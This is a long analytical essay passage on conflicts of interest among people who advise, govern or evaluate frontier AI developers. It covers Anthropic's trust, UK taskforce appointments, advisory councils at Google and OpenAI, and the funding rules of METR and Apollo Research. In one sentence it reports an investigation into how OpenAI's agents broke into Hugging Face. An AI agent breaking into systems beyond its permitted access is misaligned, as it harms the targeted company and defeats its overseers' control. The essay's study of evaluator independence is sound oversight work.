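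Much of the criticism concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose funders have spent heavily on research into extreme risks from AI. Byline Times put the grants to the taskforce's other expert researcher, David Krueger, at about $2.3 million. The funders wanted researchers to take those risks seriously, and they presumably chose Krueger because he worked on them. The grants could bias his judgement about which risks deserve the government's attention, but unlike a tie to an AI company, they gave him little reason to go easy on a developer.

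The government replied only in general terms. According to a press release of 18 October 2023, the department and the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, were responsible for identifying and addressing any actual, potential or perceived conflicts of interest he had. The Citizens asked whether the same applied to everyone else. The taskforce had said in its first progress report that all appointments would comply with the department's normal conflicts policy, and that the rules on later jobs would apply once the appointments ended. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice but received no reply. Without published declarations, outsiders could not tell whether Christiano had any OpenAI shares or had stood aside from work on Anthropic, though the department may well have handled each case properly.

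### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust limits

Anthropic's main safeguard for its trustees is the ban on a financial stake, which has become slightly stricter since Christiano's time. The Trust elects directors through a special class of stock, Class T. In 2023 Morley and colleagues wrote that these shares carried a very small financial claim. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, Class T now has no economic rights. Trustees therefore don't profit from the shares when Anthropic's value rises, so the shares give them no financial reason to avoid electing a director who would delay a profitable model.

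When Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine's appointment, it said that trustees have no financial stake "in Anthropic". This removes the interest most likely to conflict with safety, but Anthropic's public descriptions do not mention stakes in its competitors. A trustee with OpenAI shares would profit if Anthropic fell behind, and one with shares in a chip company would profit if every developer raced ahead. Any rule on such holdings would presumably be in the agreement that governs the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that the agreement was not public and that the Trust did not have to make public filings.

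Most trustees also have demanding jobs elsewhere. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four members as of October 2026, with one seat vacant. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair and the only one of the original five still serving, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, the newest trustee, is a Harvard astrophysicist who also belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

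Stubbs therefore has a formal role at an AI company while advising the state. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology earlier in 2026 after a dispute over military uses, and Anthropic was challenging the decision in court. If the Pentagon asked JASON about military AI, Stubbs would have a duty both to advise the government candidly and to help Anthropic fulfil its mission. Recusal would work well here, because JASON's other scientists could do one study without him. Fontaine's position is harder to manage, because a national security think tank can hardly avoid AI. Its readers need to know that its chief executive helps choose the directors of a leading AI developer.

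A trustee with no shares could still have a financial interest in Anthropic through donations to a charity they run. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund to give money to philanthropic organisations. At the $965 billion valuation of its May funding round, the stock would be worth about $48 billion. The founders have also committed to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The fund is separate from the Trust and may never give anything to Shah's charity. If it did, he would run an organisation that benefited from a high Anthropic share price while chairing the body that elects most of the company's board. Anthropic could prevent this by barring the fund from giving to organisations that trustees run.

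Trustees also depend on good relations with the company, which the Trust must consult on appointments. A trustee who wants another one-year term, for the fee or the influence, has some reason to avoid a bitter quarrel with Anthropic's leaders. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, because the other trustees must re-examine each member often, but it can also make members cautious.

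It isn't entirely clear how much power these disinterested people have. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important company decisions. Morley and colleagues described only a right to advance notice of them. The terms may have changed, or the newspaper may have been loosely describing the Trust's power over the board. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

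Anthropic's founders may be able to refuse the director who would give the Trust its majority on the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, the Trust elects three of the seven directors directly and nominates a fourth, who needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control. The Standard confirms that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, will sit on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board. The founders therefore owe part of their influence over the committee to a body meant to be independent of them.

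The ban on holding a financial stake applies to trustees but does not automatically extend to the directors they elect. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require such a committee at every AI start-up. A committee makes particular directors responsible for safety, but it still needs rules about what its members may own and who else they may work for.

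### From California's AI study to an Anthropic executive post

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career illustrates another interest that the Trust's rules don't cover, the hope of a job. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a later California AI bill that became law. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, the law protects whistleblowers and requires developers with high revenue to report on their standards and on incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In January 2026 Cuéllar became a trustee while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution he led until July. In August he left the Trust and became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

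The study is not good evidence of a conflict. He had no announced tie to Anthropic when he worked on it, and the law that followed put duties on the company. Those duties were arguably light, since the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. But legislators set the fine, and a company can endorse a law it finds easy to comply with without having done favours for the people who wrote it.

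His move from trustee to executive is more troubling. For about seven months he shared the power to elect directors who supervise Anthropic's managers, and then he took a job reporting to one of those managers, Daniela Amodei. The OECD's point about officials who negotiate their next job while in office applies directly to him, though when he and Anthropic began discussing the job is not public. If they talked for months, he had a strong interest in pleasing the company during that time, but if the offer came suddenly in August and he resigned at once, the conflict was brief.

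He may also have liked the company. When he joined the Trust, he said in a statement Anthropic published that the company's leadership had "demonstrated a genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of its work on society. He was right to resign, since he could hardly have supervised a board that oversaw his own manager. Anthropic gained someone with long experience of government, and its announcement says he will lead its policy work and its relationships with governments worldwide.

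After Cuéllar's move, the remaining trustees know that a trustee can go straight to a senior post at Anthropic, which may make some of them slower to oppose its executives. A cooling-off period of a year or two would weaken that incentive. Sunak waited more than a year after leaving office to join Anthropic and still had to accept limits on his work. Cuéllar, who had held far more direct power over the company, joined it in the same month he left the Trust.

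### Karnofsky's disclosure of a conflict through marriage

Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy director who once lived with Christiano, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and used to work at OpenAI. When he was considering whether to work on safety standards for AI companies, he published an account of what the marriage meant for his independence. At the time, Amodei had equity in both companies. She had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but the pledge was not legally binding, and she had made no such pledge for her OpenAI shares.

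This is much fuller than most disclosures. It names the companies involved, gives the share of the Anthropic holding that the couple expected to give away, and notes that they could change their minds. It does not give the value of the shares, so it is hard to judge how severe the conflict is. The unpledged fifth could still be worth a lot. At the May 2026 valuation, a 1% stake in Anthropic would be worth $9.65 billion, and a fifth of that would be $1.93 billion. The pledged shares matter too, because if they rise in value, a donor can do more for the causes she cares about.

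Karnofsky said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he wasn't sure everyone knew about it. He also planned to discuss it before taking any formal role. He thought he might have to limit himself to advice without formal powers, or even leave the field. For the time being he was exploring options and giving informal advice, which he considered appropriate.

He pointed out that many of the people who would comment on safety standards worked for AI companies. Their conflict was more direct than his, and he didn't think it could exclude them from the discussion. This is a fair argument for letting him speak, but a less persuasive one for giving him a vote, because people know that a company's employee speaks for the company but may take an outside philanthropist for a neutral party. His habit of announcing the marriage at meetings addresses this for those in the room, but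 not for someone who later reads the finished standard.

He could also influence people he had never met. According to The Citizens, he advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center in 2023, when it was a partner of the British government. The center so had a founder who was an Anthropic trustee and an adviser who was married to Anthropic's president. Both ties were public, but a British official judging the center's independence would have had to find each one and consider them together.

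### The cases by type

Sunak appears twice in the table because he moved from public office into the industry and then worked for two companies with competing interests. Christiano also moved between roles, having worked earlier at OpenAI, but the posts he held simultaneously in 2023 created the more serious conflict.

| Type of tie | Person | Posts or interests | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
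| Simultaneous ties to rivals | Rishi Sunak | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic from October 2025 | Pay given to charity; no rule on the rivalry |
| | Holden Karnofsky | Wife's equity in Anthropic and OpenAI | Disclosure; non-binding pledge of 80% of her Anthropic shares |
| Company tie plus public office | Paul Christiano | Anthropic trustee and UK taskforce researcher in 2023 | No Anthropic stake; department's conflicts policy |
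| | Matt Clifford | Co-founder of a firm that DeepMind's founders backed; UK summit representative in 2023 | Sabbatical; department's conflicts policy |
| | Yoshua Bengio | Head of an institute with Google funding; UK taskforce member in 2023 | Department's conflicts policy |
| | Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic trustee from October 2026; member of JASON | No Anthropic stake |
| Movement in sequence | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California study in 2025; Anthropic trustee in January 2026; Anthropic executive in August 2026 | No Anthropic stake while a trustee; resignation from the Trust |
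| | Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until July 2024; company adviser from October 2025 | Limits on lobbying, contact and advice until July 2026 |

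## The case that a company tie ends an adviser's independence

Safeguards such as Hendrycks's nominal pay and the ban on Anthropic's trustees owning its shares left other interests in place. Some critics conclude that no safeguards are enough, and that anyone who depends on a developer for money, access or standing should not be presented as an independent voice on the industry.

This argument is about whether an adviser with a company tie should be called independent. She may be honest and useful to the company and still mislead the public if newspapers quote her as a neutral expert. Byline Times raised the same worry about the members of Britain's AI taskforce when it asked, "can we trust them to keep us safe?"

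### How dependence works on an adviser

An adviser may censor herself even if the company never threatens her and she wants nothing for herself. Suppose she expects to persuade the company to fix three safety problems a year for the next five years if she keeps her access. She then finds a problem that it refuses to fix. Going public would force the company to act, but she thinks there is a 30% chance that she would also lose her access. She would get one problem fixed but lose an expected 4.5 future fixes, which is 30% of fifteen. So she keeps quiet for the sake of safety, unless the new problem is at least 4.5 times as serious as the usual ones. If she still expects five more years of access when the next dispute comes, she will reach the same answer, and she may never speak out.

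Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many organisations that assess AI models are small and can come to depend on regular contracts from one company. Their staff may have come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell, or may later take jobs at the companies they assessed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

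Confidentiality may prevent advisers from speaking publicly when they want to. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, releases a risky model and announces that outside experts reviewed it. The announcement is true, but most readers will take it to mean that the experts approved. If one of them advised against the release, she cannot correct that impression without revealing what she learned in confidence.

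Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. She once told an interviewer that she would not describe its work up to then as "meaningful oversight". METR had done some of that work under confidentiality agreements, so it had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something concerning.

An adviser can also come to see problems the company's way without noticing. The company decides what to brief her on, and she spends her time on the questions its staff ask. After a year of advising on how to release models more safely, she may have stopped asking whether the company should be building them. Weak evaluation methods probably make this worse, because they leave more to judgement. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less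 accurate as systems grow more complex. The effect is hard to document, because an adviser who has absorbed a company's assumptions looks much the same from outside as one who has learned something and changed her mind.

A company can also benefit from an adviser's reputation, even if the adviser's judgement is unaffected. When xAI launched in 2023, its website named Hendrycks as an adviser and identified him as the director of the Center for AI Safety. His name gained xAI some trust without the company giving up any control. In an online discussion of the launch, one person asked why anyone would think of xAI as safety-conscious. Another answered that Hendrycks advised it, and "That counts for something." The second person did not mention any advice he had given or anything xAI had done in response.

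### The Center for AI Safety's claim to neutrality

In the same discussion, a critic gave an early and fairly complete statement of the strict view. The critic argued that the center had used its name and its statement on extinction to make itself a public representative of the whole field. At the time, researchers and policymakers were arguing over whether talk of extinction distracted people from harms that AI was already causing, and whether the leading companies encouraged it for that reason. The critic thought the field needed neutral coordinating bodies with no obvious conflicts of interest, and that the center could no longer fill that role once it advised xAI.

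The critic gave three reasons. Policymakers would reasonably suspect hidden motives behind the center's advocacy, whether or not the tie affected anybody's judgement. The critic also had little confidence in xAI's founders, because their main safety idea was to build a "maximally curious" AI that would find humanity too interesting to destroy. And if xAI turned out to want only the appearance of safety, a tie to a prominent organisation would help it more than a tie to an obscure one.

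Hendrycks replied that without him there would probably have been no safety advice at all. The critic asked whether he could have advised xAI privately or sent someone else. Private advice would have kept xAI from using his name, but it would also have been a secret tie, which is worse for anyone who later has to judge his views on regulation. Sending a less prominent researcher is a better suggestion because it would have protected the center's neutrality, though Musk might not have listened. Another participant noted that a public role gives a well-known adviser the power to embarrass the company by leaving. That threat is weaker if a confidentiality agreement stops the adviser from explaining why.

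The argument depends on the center being, or wanting to be, a neutral coordinator. The critic conceded that this might be wrong, and one participant argued that "center" was mostly another word for "institute". The center also later campaigned for particular laws, which would be difficult for a neutral coordinator even without a tie to xAI. Another commenter predicted that the tie would badly complicate its lobbying. But in the dispute over SB 1047 a year later, critics focused on Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan and made much less of his post at xAI.

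### The charge against evaluation work

In a 2026 essay, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, extended the criticism from one person to the whole field of frontier model testing. The adviser argued that evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, which Sunak had launched as the AI Safety Institute, had ended up helping the companies.

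The essayist first argues that tests protect nobody unless someone has to act on the results, and knew of no outside evaluation that had ever blocked or delayed a model's release. The essayist also argues that companies should have to show that their research will not cause a catastrophe, whereas evaluators let the work continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Even a clean result proves little, since the AI Security Institute states that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

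The third argument is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Developers decide which evaluators get access to their models, when they get it and what they must keep secret. The essayist reported that insiders had said they could not criticise the companies publicly without losing this access. Some evaluators also list developers as partners, and staff move between the two sides. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the institute's chief technology officer had led a team at OpenAI.

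Only the third argument concerns conflicts of interest. The first two would apply even to evaluators with guaranteed access and public funding, because no company would have to act on their results. Readers who disagreed with the essay pointed out that rules had begun to appear. For example, Koivula and Tlaie note that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires independent assessments in some cases. Other readers argued that legislators find it easier to require evaluation when competent evaluators already exist.

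That is plausible, but voluntary evaluation can also give a government a reason to delay regulation. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR reported the accord as a sign that there would be no regulation for now. The essayist could fairly cite this as a case of evaluators being used in place of a law, although the US government might have avoided regulation anyway.

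The evidence for the third argument is weaker than it looks. The insiders are anonymous, and the essay reports their words second-hand. Working at a developer also doesn't always make someone sympathetic to it. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Barnes had been one of the most openly critical employees at OpenAI. She left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and partly because she expected to push for safety more effectively from outside.

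One reader compared evaluators to financial regulators, who often come from Wall Street because few other people understand the business, and argued that critics should look at what evaluators do instead of whom they know. The essayist replied that associations are still evidence, and thought, for instance, that Karnofsky's connections had made his move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic predictable. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the general point is sound, because an association can make bias more likely without proving it.

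The essayist also had an interest, and disclosed it. The essay advised donors to consider moving their money from evaluation to campaigning, and suggested ControlAI as a recipient.

The critics gained a more specific complaint in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive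 information.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If the researchers are right, a developer can limit what evaluators learn by disciplining its own staff, and the evaluators may never find out what they missed.

### Advisory councils at Google and OpenAI

Advisory councils are a good test of how much influence outsiders have without power, because companies usually publicize them and state their purpose. Google announced one on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included a former US deputy secretary of state and an Oxford philosopher. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) said they would consider difficult questions such as facial recognition, meet four times that year and provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions but gave the members no power over its decisions. It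 listed their institutions beside their names but said that they did not speak for those institutions.

Google wanted outside experts to help it avoid press scandals and employee protests, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). The council it appointed led to both. Privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat within a week, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Almost a thousand people, including Google employees and academics, signed a letter against the council's makeup, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The employees' petition called for the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on immigrants and LGBTQ people. Google ended the council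 on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reports that it had never met.

The members therefore had no chance to stop anything at Google. Acquisti could refuse to lend his name, which is about the only power an invited adviser has. The employees had no formal say over the council, but Google needed them, and their protest helped to end the council. The episode is weak evidence on whether ties corrupt judgement, since the petition was about one member's politics and not anybody's dependence on Google.

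OpenAI's council lasted long enough to give advice. The company introduced it on 14 October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT affects people's well-being, with members from fields such as psychology, paediatrics and human-computer interaction. OpenAI had already consulted some of them informally about parental controls. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they helped decide which controls to build first, and their feedback shaped the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The company added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The following February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that council experts were also helping with a feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact.

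The members had much less influence over OpenAI's decision to allow erotica. Hours after the company introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an erotic mode for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The members expressed strong reservations, but in January 2026 OpenAI told them it was going ahead. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, describes the members as "unanimous—and furious". One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the erotic mode.

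Figures on OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages supported the worry about minors. At one point, the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof.

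Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month, which a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times. News outlets disagree about how much credit the council deserves. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those whose resistance ended the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says the decision followed concerns from employees and investors, and mentions that the council had opposed the plan earlier.

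The order of events favours the second account. The council's unanimous objection in January did not change the plan, and OpenAI shelved it only after people whose work and money the company needed also objected. The council members may still have helped indirectly. The Journal reported their anger after the postponement but before OpenAI shelved the feature, and bad publicity could have made investors more nervous.

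The dispute also counts against part of the strict view. OpenAI had picked these advisers, and they still told it bluntly that it was wrong, so a tie does not always make people timid in private. But the public learned of their objections through a leak, about two months after the meeting. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's announcements would have known that experts were advising it on well-being and could reasonably have assumed they approved of the erotic mode.

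### Where the strict view goes too far

Excluding everyone with a company tie would remove many of the people who understand the systems best. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies and well-funded non-profits now do much of the safety research that universities might once have done. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. Many experts therefore gained their knowledge through access that a developer gave them.

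Supporters of the strict view can reply that they object only to the label "independent" and would let these people speak as company advisers. That answer works well for a legislative hearing but less well where a rule or promise calls for an independent assessor, as the White House accord does. If depending on a developer for access disqualifies an assessor, METR and Apollo Research could not fill that role under current arrangements, and it is not obvious who could.

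The claim that company ties silence people is also too broad. An Open Philanthropy employee once shared a colleague's list of about 30 times the foundation's staff or grantees had publicly criticised frontier AI companies. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Karnofsky, its former head, is married to Anthropic's president, so critics might have expected its grantees to be careful. Some grantees had also signed an open letter calling for AI company employees to be free to warn the public.

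The colleague chose the list's examples by hand, and two came from journalists whose publication the foundation had never funded. A list of critics also cannot show how many people kept quiet. More importantly, most grantees depended on the foundation and not directly on a developer. Barnes is a better example, because METR still needed the companies' cooperation when she said openly that its work was not yet meaningful oversight. But she was criticising the arrangement in general, and a complaint about one company's model would have been riskier.

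The strict view is least persuasive when people can check an adviser's arguments for themselves. Hendrycks had a post at xAI when he backed SB 1047, but legislators could still read the bill, consult their own lawyers and decide whether its definitions made sense. If he had told them that xAI's internal tests were good enough, they would have had to rely on his word, and the tie would have mattered a great deal.

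Experts often mix arguments with factual claims based on inside knowledge. An adviser might argue, for example, that a bill would be cheap to comply with because developers already run the tests it requires. Legislators can assess the argument whoever makes it, but she could only know from inside that developers run those tests, so legislators should ask to see the company's records to check that claim.

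## The case for accepting ties and managing them

A legislator who obtained a developer's internal records would still need someone to interpret them. Many people who could do this have worked for a developer, own shares in one or rely on one for access. Some researchers therefore want to accept company ties and limit the damage with explicit rules. They doubt that an equally capable adviser without ties would replace one who was turned away. They think it more likely that the company would check its own work, or that an outsider would have to guess from what the company had published.

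Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the most detailed case for accepting ties and managing them. They want outside auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential material such as records of training and internal decisions. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and the details take expertise to understand.

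### Scarce experts and inside access

Many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Former employees may be unable to sell quickly, since many of these companies are still private. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all such people could leave too few qualified auditors.

Evaluators also compete with developers for staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes told potential donors that METR had to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers. She explained that companies' arguments for the safety of their models were becoming more complex and increasingly depended on details of how the companies had trained those models. Someone who has never worked near frontier training may not notice when such an argument leaves something out.

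Even a very good evaluator can do little without access. METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. They had early versions but not the final one, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). METR considers that access too limited for a proper evaluation. METR's *Featured Research* lists 21 assessments since then and marks 18 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers let anyone download. One of the partnerships investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which METR could hardly have reconstructed from outside.

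A tied evaluator with good access can be more useful than an unbiased one without it. Suppose an outsider with no ties and only public access finds 30% of the serious hidden flaws in new models and reports them all. An evaluator with inside access finds 80% but withholds a quarter of them to protect the relationship, so it reports 60%. The public learns of twice as many flaws from the tied evaluator. The outsider would do better only if the tied evaluator withheld more than 62.5% of its findings.

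Under the same assumptions, if the tied evaluator reports nothing, the chance that the model has a serious flaw is about 9%. A reader who assumes that the evaluator reports everything it finds will underestimate the risk, putting it at about 5%. The case for accepting ties therefore depends on how much evaluators suppress, which outsiders cannot observe. Good rules have to reduce suppression and give readers some idea of how much remains.

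Companies also cause part of the shortage of experts. Barnes has written that companies' willingness to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than METR's capacity or expertise did. She thought it would be misleading to conclude that developers were eager for oversight but could not find anyone competent. If she is right, wider access would create more experts, which weakens the shortage as a reason to tolerate ties.

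### Which shares an auditor can own

Brundage and colleagues say that individual auditors should generally have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but they relax this rule in a footnote because so many experts own shares. The lead auditor should still hold no shares in the audited company and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit can keep their shares but should disclose them. Similarly, if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many recent employees of frontier developers, some could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

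The compromise puts the strictest rule on the person responsible for the conclusions, but a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to check a shareholder's work, but it helps less if the shareholder is the only team member who understands the test.

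The ban also covers only shares in the audited company. A lead auditor who owns OpenAI shares could assess Anthropic and might profit from a harsh report. Anthropic's public rules for its trustees have the same gap. Index funds raise a smaller problem, since their owners may indirectly hold small stakes in several developers. Brundage and colleagues propose adapting existing guidance on investments for such cases.

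Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms not to depend too heavily on one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI audit firm could easily exceed it. If five developers supplied all of a firm's income in equal shares, each would account for 20%. To get every developer below 15%, the firm would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere, and to get them below 10%, more than half. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. That would be practical, but it would permit more dependence in a field where a client can withdraw access as well as fees.

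### METR's and Apollo's policies

METR and Apollo Research fund their evaluations in nearly opposite ways. METR relies on donations and has taken no money from AI companies. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, and that it generally asks clients for the market rate.

| Issue | METR | Apollo Research |
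|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | Generally the market rate; never dependent on results |
| Other money | No donations from frontier company employees or at their direction | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Free model access | Accepts it for evaluations, research and engineering | Published rules do not mention it |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Recuses them from that evaluation |
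| Sensitive information | Six levels of confidentiality | As few people as practical |

Because METR charges nothing, no developer can threaten its payroll by ending a contract, and METR can turn down a badly designed evaluation without losing income. But developers give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", tokens being the units of text by which companies usually charge for using a model. Barnes acknowledged that free access creates a conflicting incentive and said several companies provided it for METR's research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. Free tokens are probably a weaker influence than cash, since METR can't pay its staff with them, but if a developer withdrew them, METR would have to raise the money to replace them or do less research.

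Barnes previously said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. Half was a generous ceiling for an organisation that judged the donors' employers. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation by frontier company employees or at their direction, so an employee cannot give through a fund instead.

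The ban covers employees, but not everyone else with an interest in a developer. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded. Donors may also influence METR in the opposite direction, since those who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming findings. However, METR has enough different funders that none obviously controls it.

Apollo charges developers an explicit fee for a piece of work and owes them nothing further. Its ban on side grants matters because otherwise a company could pay a modest fee for an evaluation and then reward a friendly evaluator with a much larger research grant. The free access that METR gets for general research looks rather like a non-cash form of the side grants that Apollo refuses.

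But Apollo may want the next contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on results, the auditor may think that future work or continued access does. They want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that avoid this dependence. Apollo also treats client fees as temporary, until the field can support something better.

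Apollo's recusal rule is stricter than the compromise for auditors because it bars anyone with a financial interest from working on the evaluation, not just from leading it. This suggests an evaluator can sometimes find enough people without shares. It does not prove that every frontier developer could have a full audit on those terms, because a large audit would need many more specialists.

METR's model gives developers less financial influence than Apollo's, but it depends on philanthropists, who may not want to pay for routine work indefinitely. If a law required regular audits of every frontier developer, fees like Apollo's would be easier to sustain than philanthropic funding, though preferably someone other than the developer would choose the auditor.

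METR has another conflict, unrelated to fees. It helped propose the kind of safety policy that most major developers now have, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. It has advised developers on these policies, and it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models three times between October 2025 and May 2026. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assessment strictly separate from consulting. METR was not selling advice, but because it promoted this approach, it could find it harder to conclude that the whole approach was inadequate.

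### Work for several developers at once

Both organisations' rules allow them to work for competing companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and xAI has also given it access and tokens. Working with several companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them. It also lets its staff compare companies' practices, so they are more likely to notice when one developer's precautions are weaker than a rival's.

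The main risk to the companies is that their secrets will leak. Brundage and colleagues note this concern about shared auditors and suggest borrowing from company mergers, where a "clean team" sees confidential material but takes no part in decisions that the material could distort. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, that limit who knows what. Apollo gives each person as little sensitive information as practical.

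These precautions protect developers from one another, but they can make the evaluator less useful. If one METR team found a way around a developer's safeguards that would also work on a rival's model, confidentiality could prevent it from telling the team that tested the rival. METR also applies its levels to information about its funding and its relationships with companies. It publishes a good deal about both, but anything it kept confidential could be what a reader needed to judge a conflict.

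Losing one developer's goodwill would matter less to an evaluator with five partners, but having several partners doesn't help if they all want the same thing. All five might dislike a report that criticised the industry's shared methods.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, produced AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on its results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

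SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, has published how it applies these clauses. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no funding for others, and it states which in each public report. It does not let developers control its work financially or organisationally, and it discloses other conflicts relevant to an assessment. The standard therefore allows evaluators to charge developers, as long as they tell readers.

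Other parts of AEF-1 matter as much for independence. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see each report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide poor results. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the change materially affects the conclusions.

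That last practice is particularly useful because readers can better judge a redacted report if they know whether the missing part mattered. *Audit Cards* (2025) gives a broader reason to include such details in the report itself: an evaluation's results depend on its context as well as its technical methods. Readers can't tell from a general conflicts policy on a website which interests were present in a particular test.

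### Barnes's OpenAI shares and the argument over staff equity

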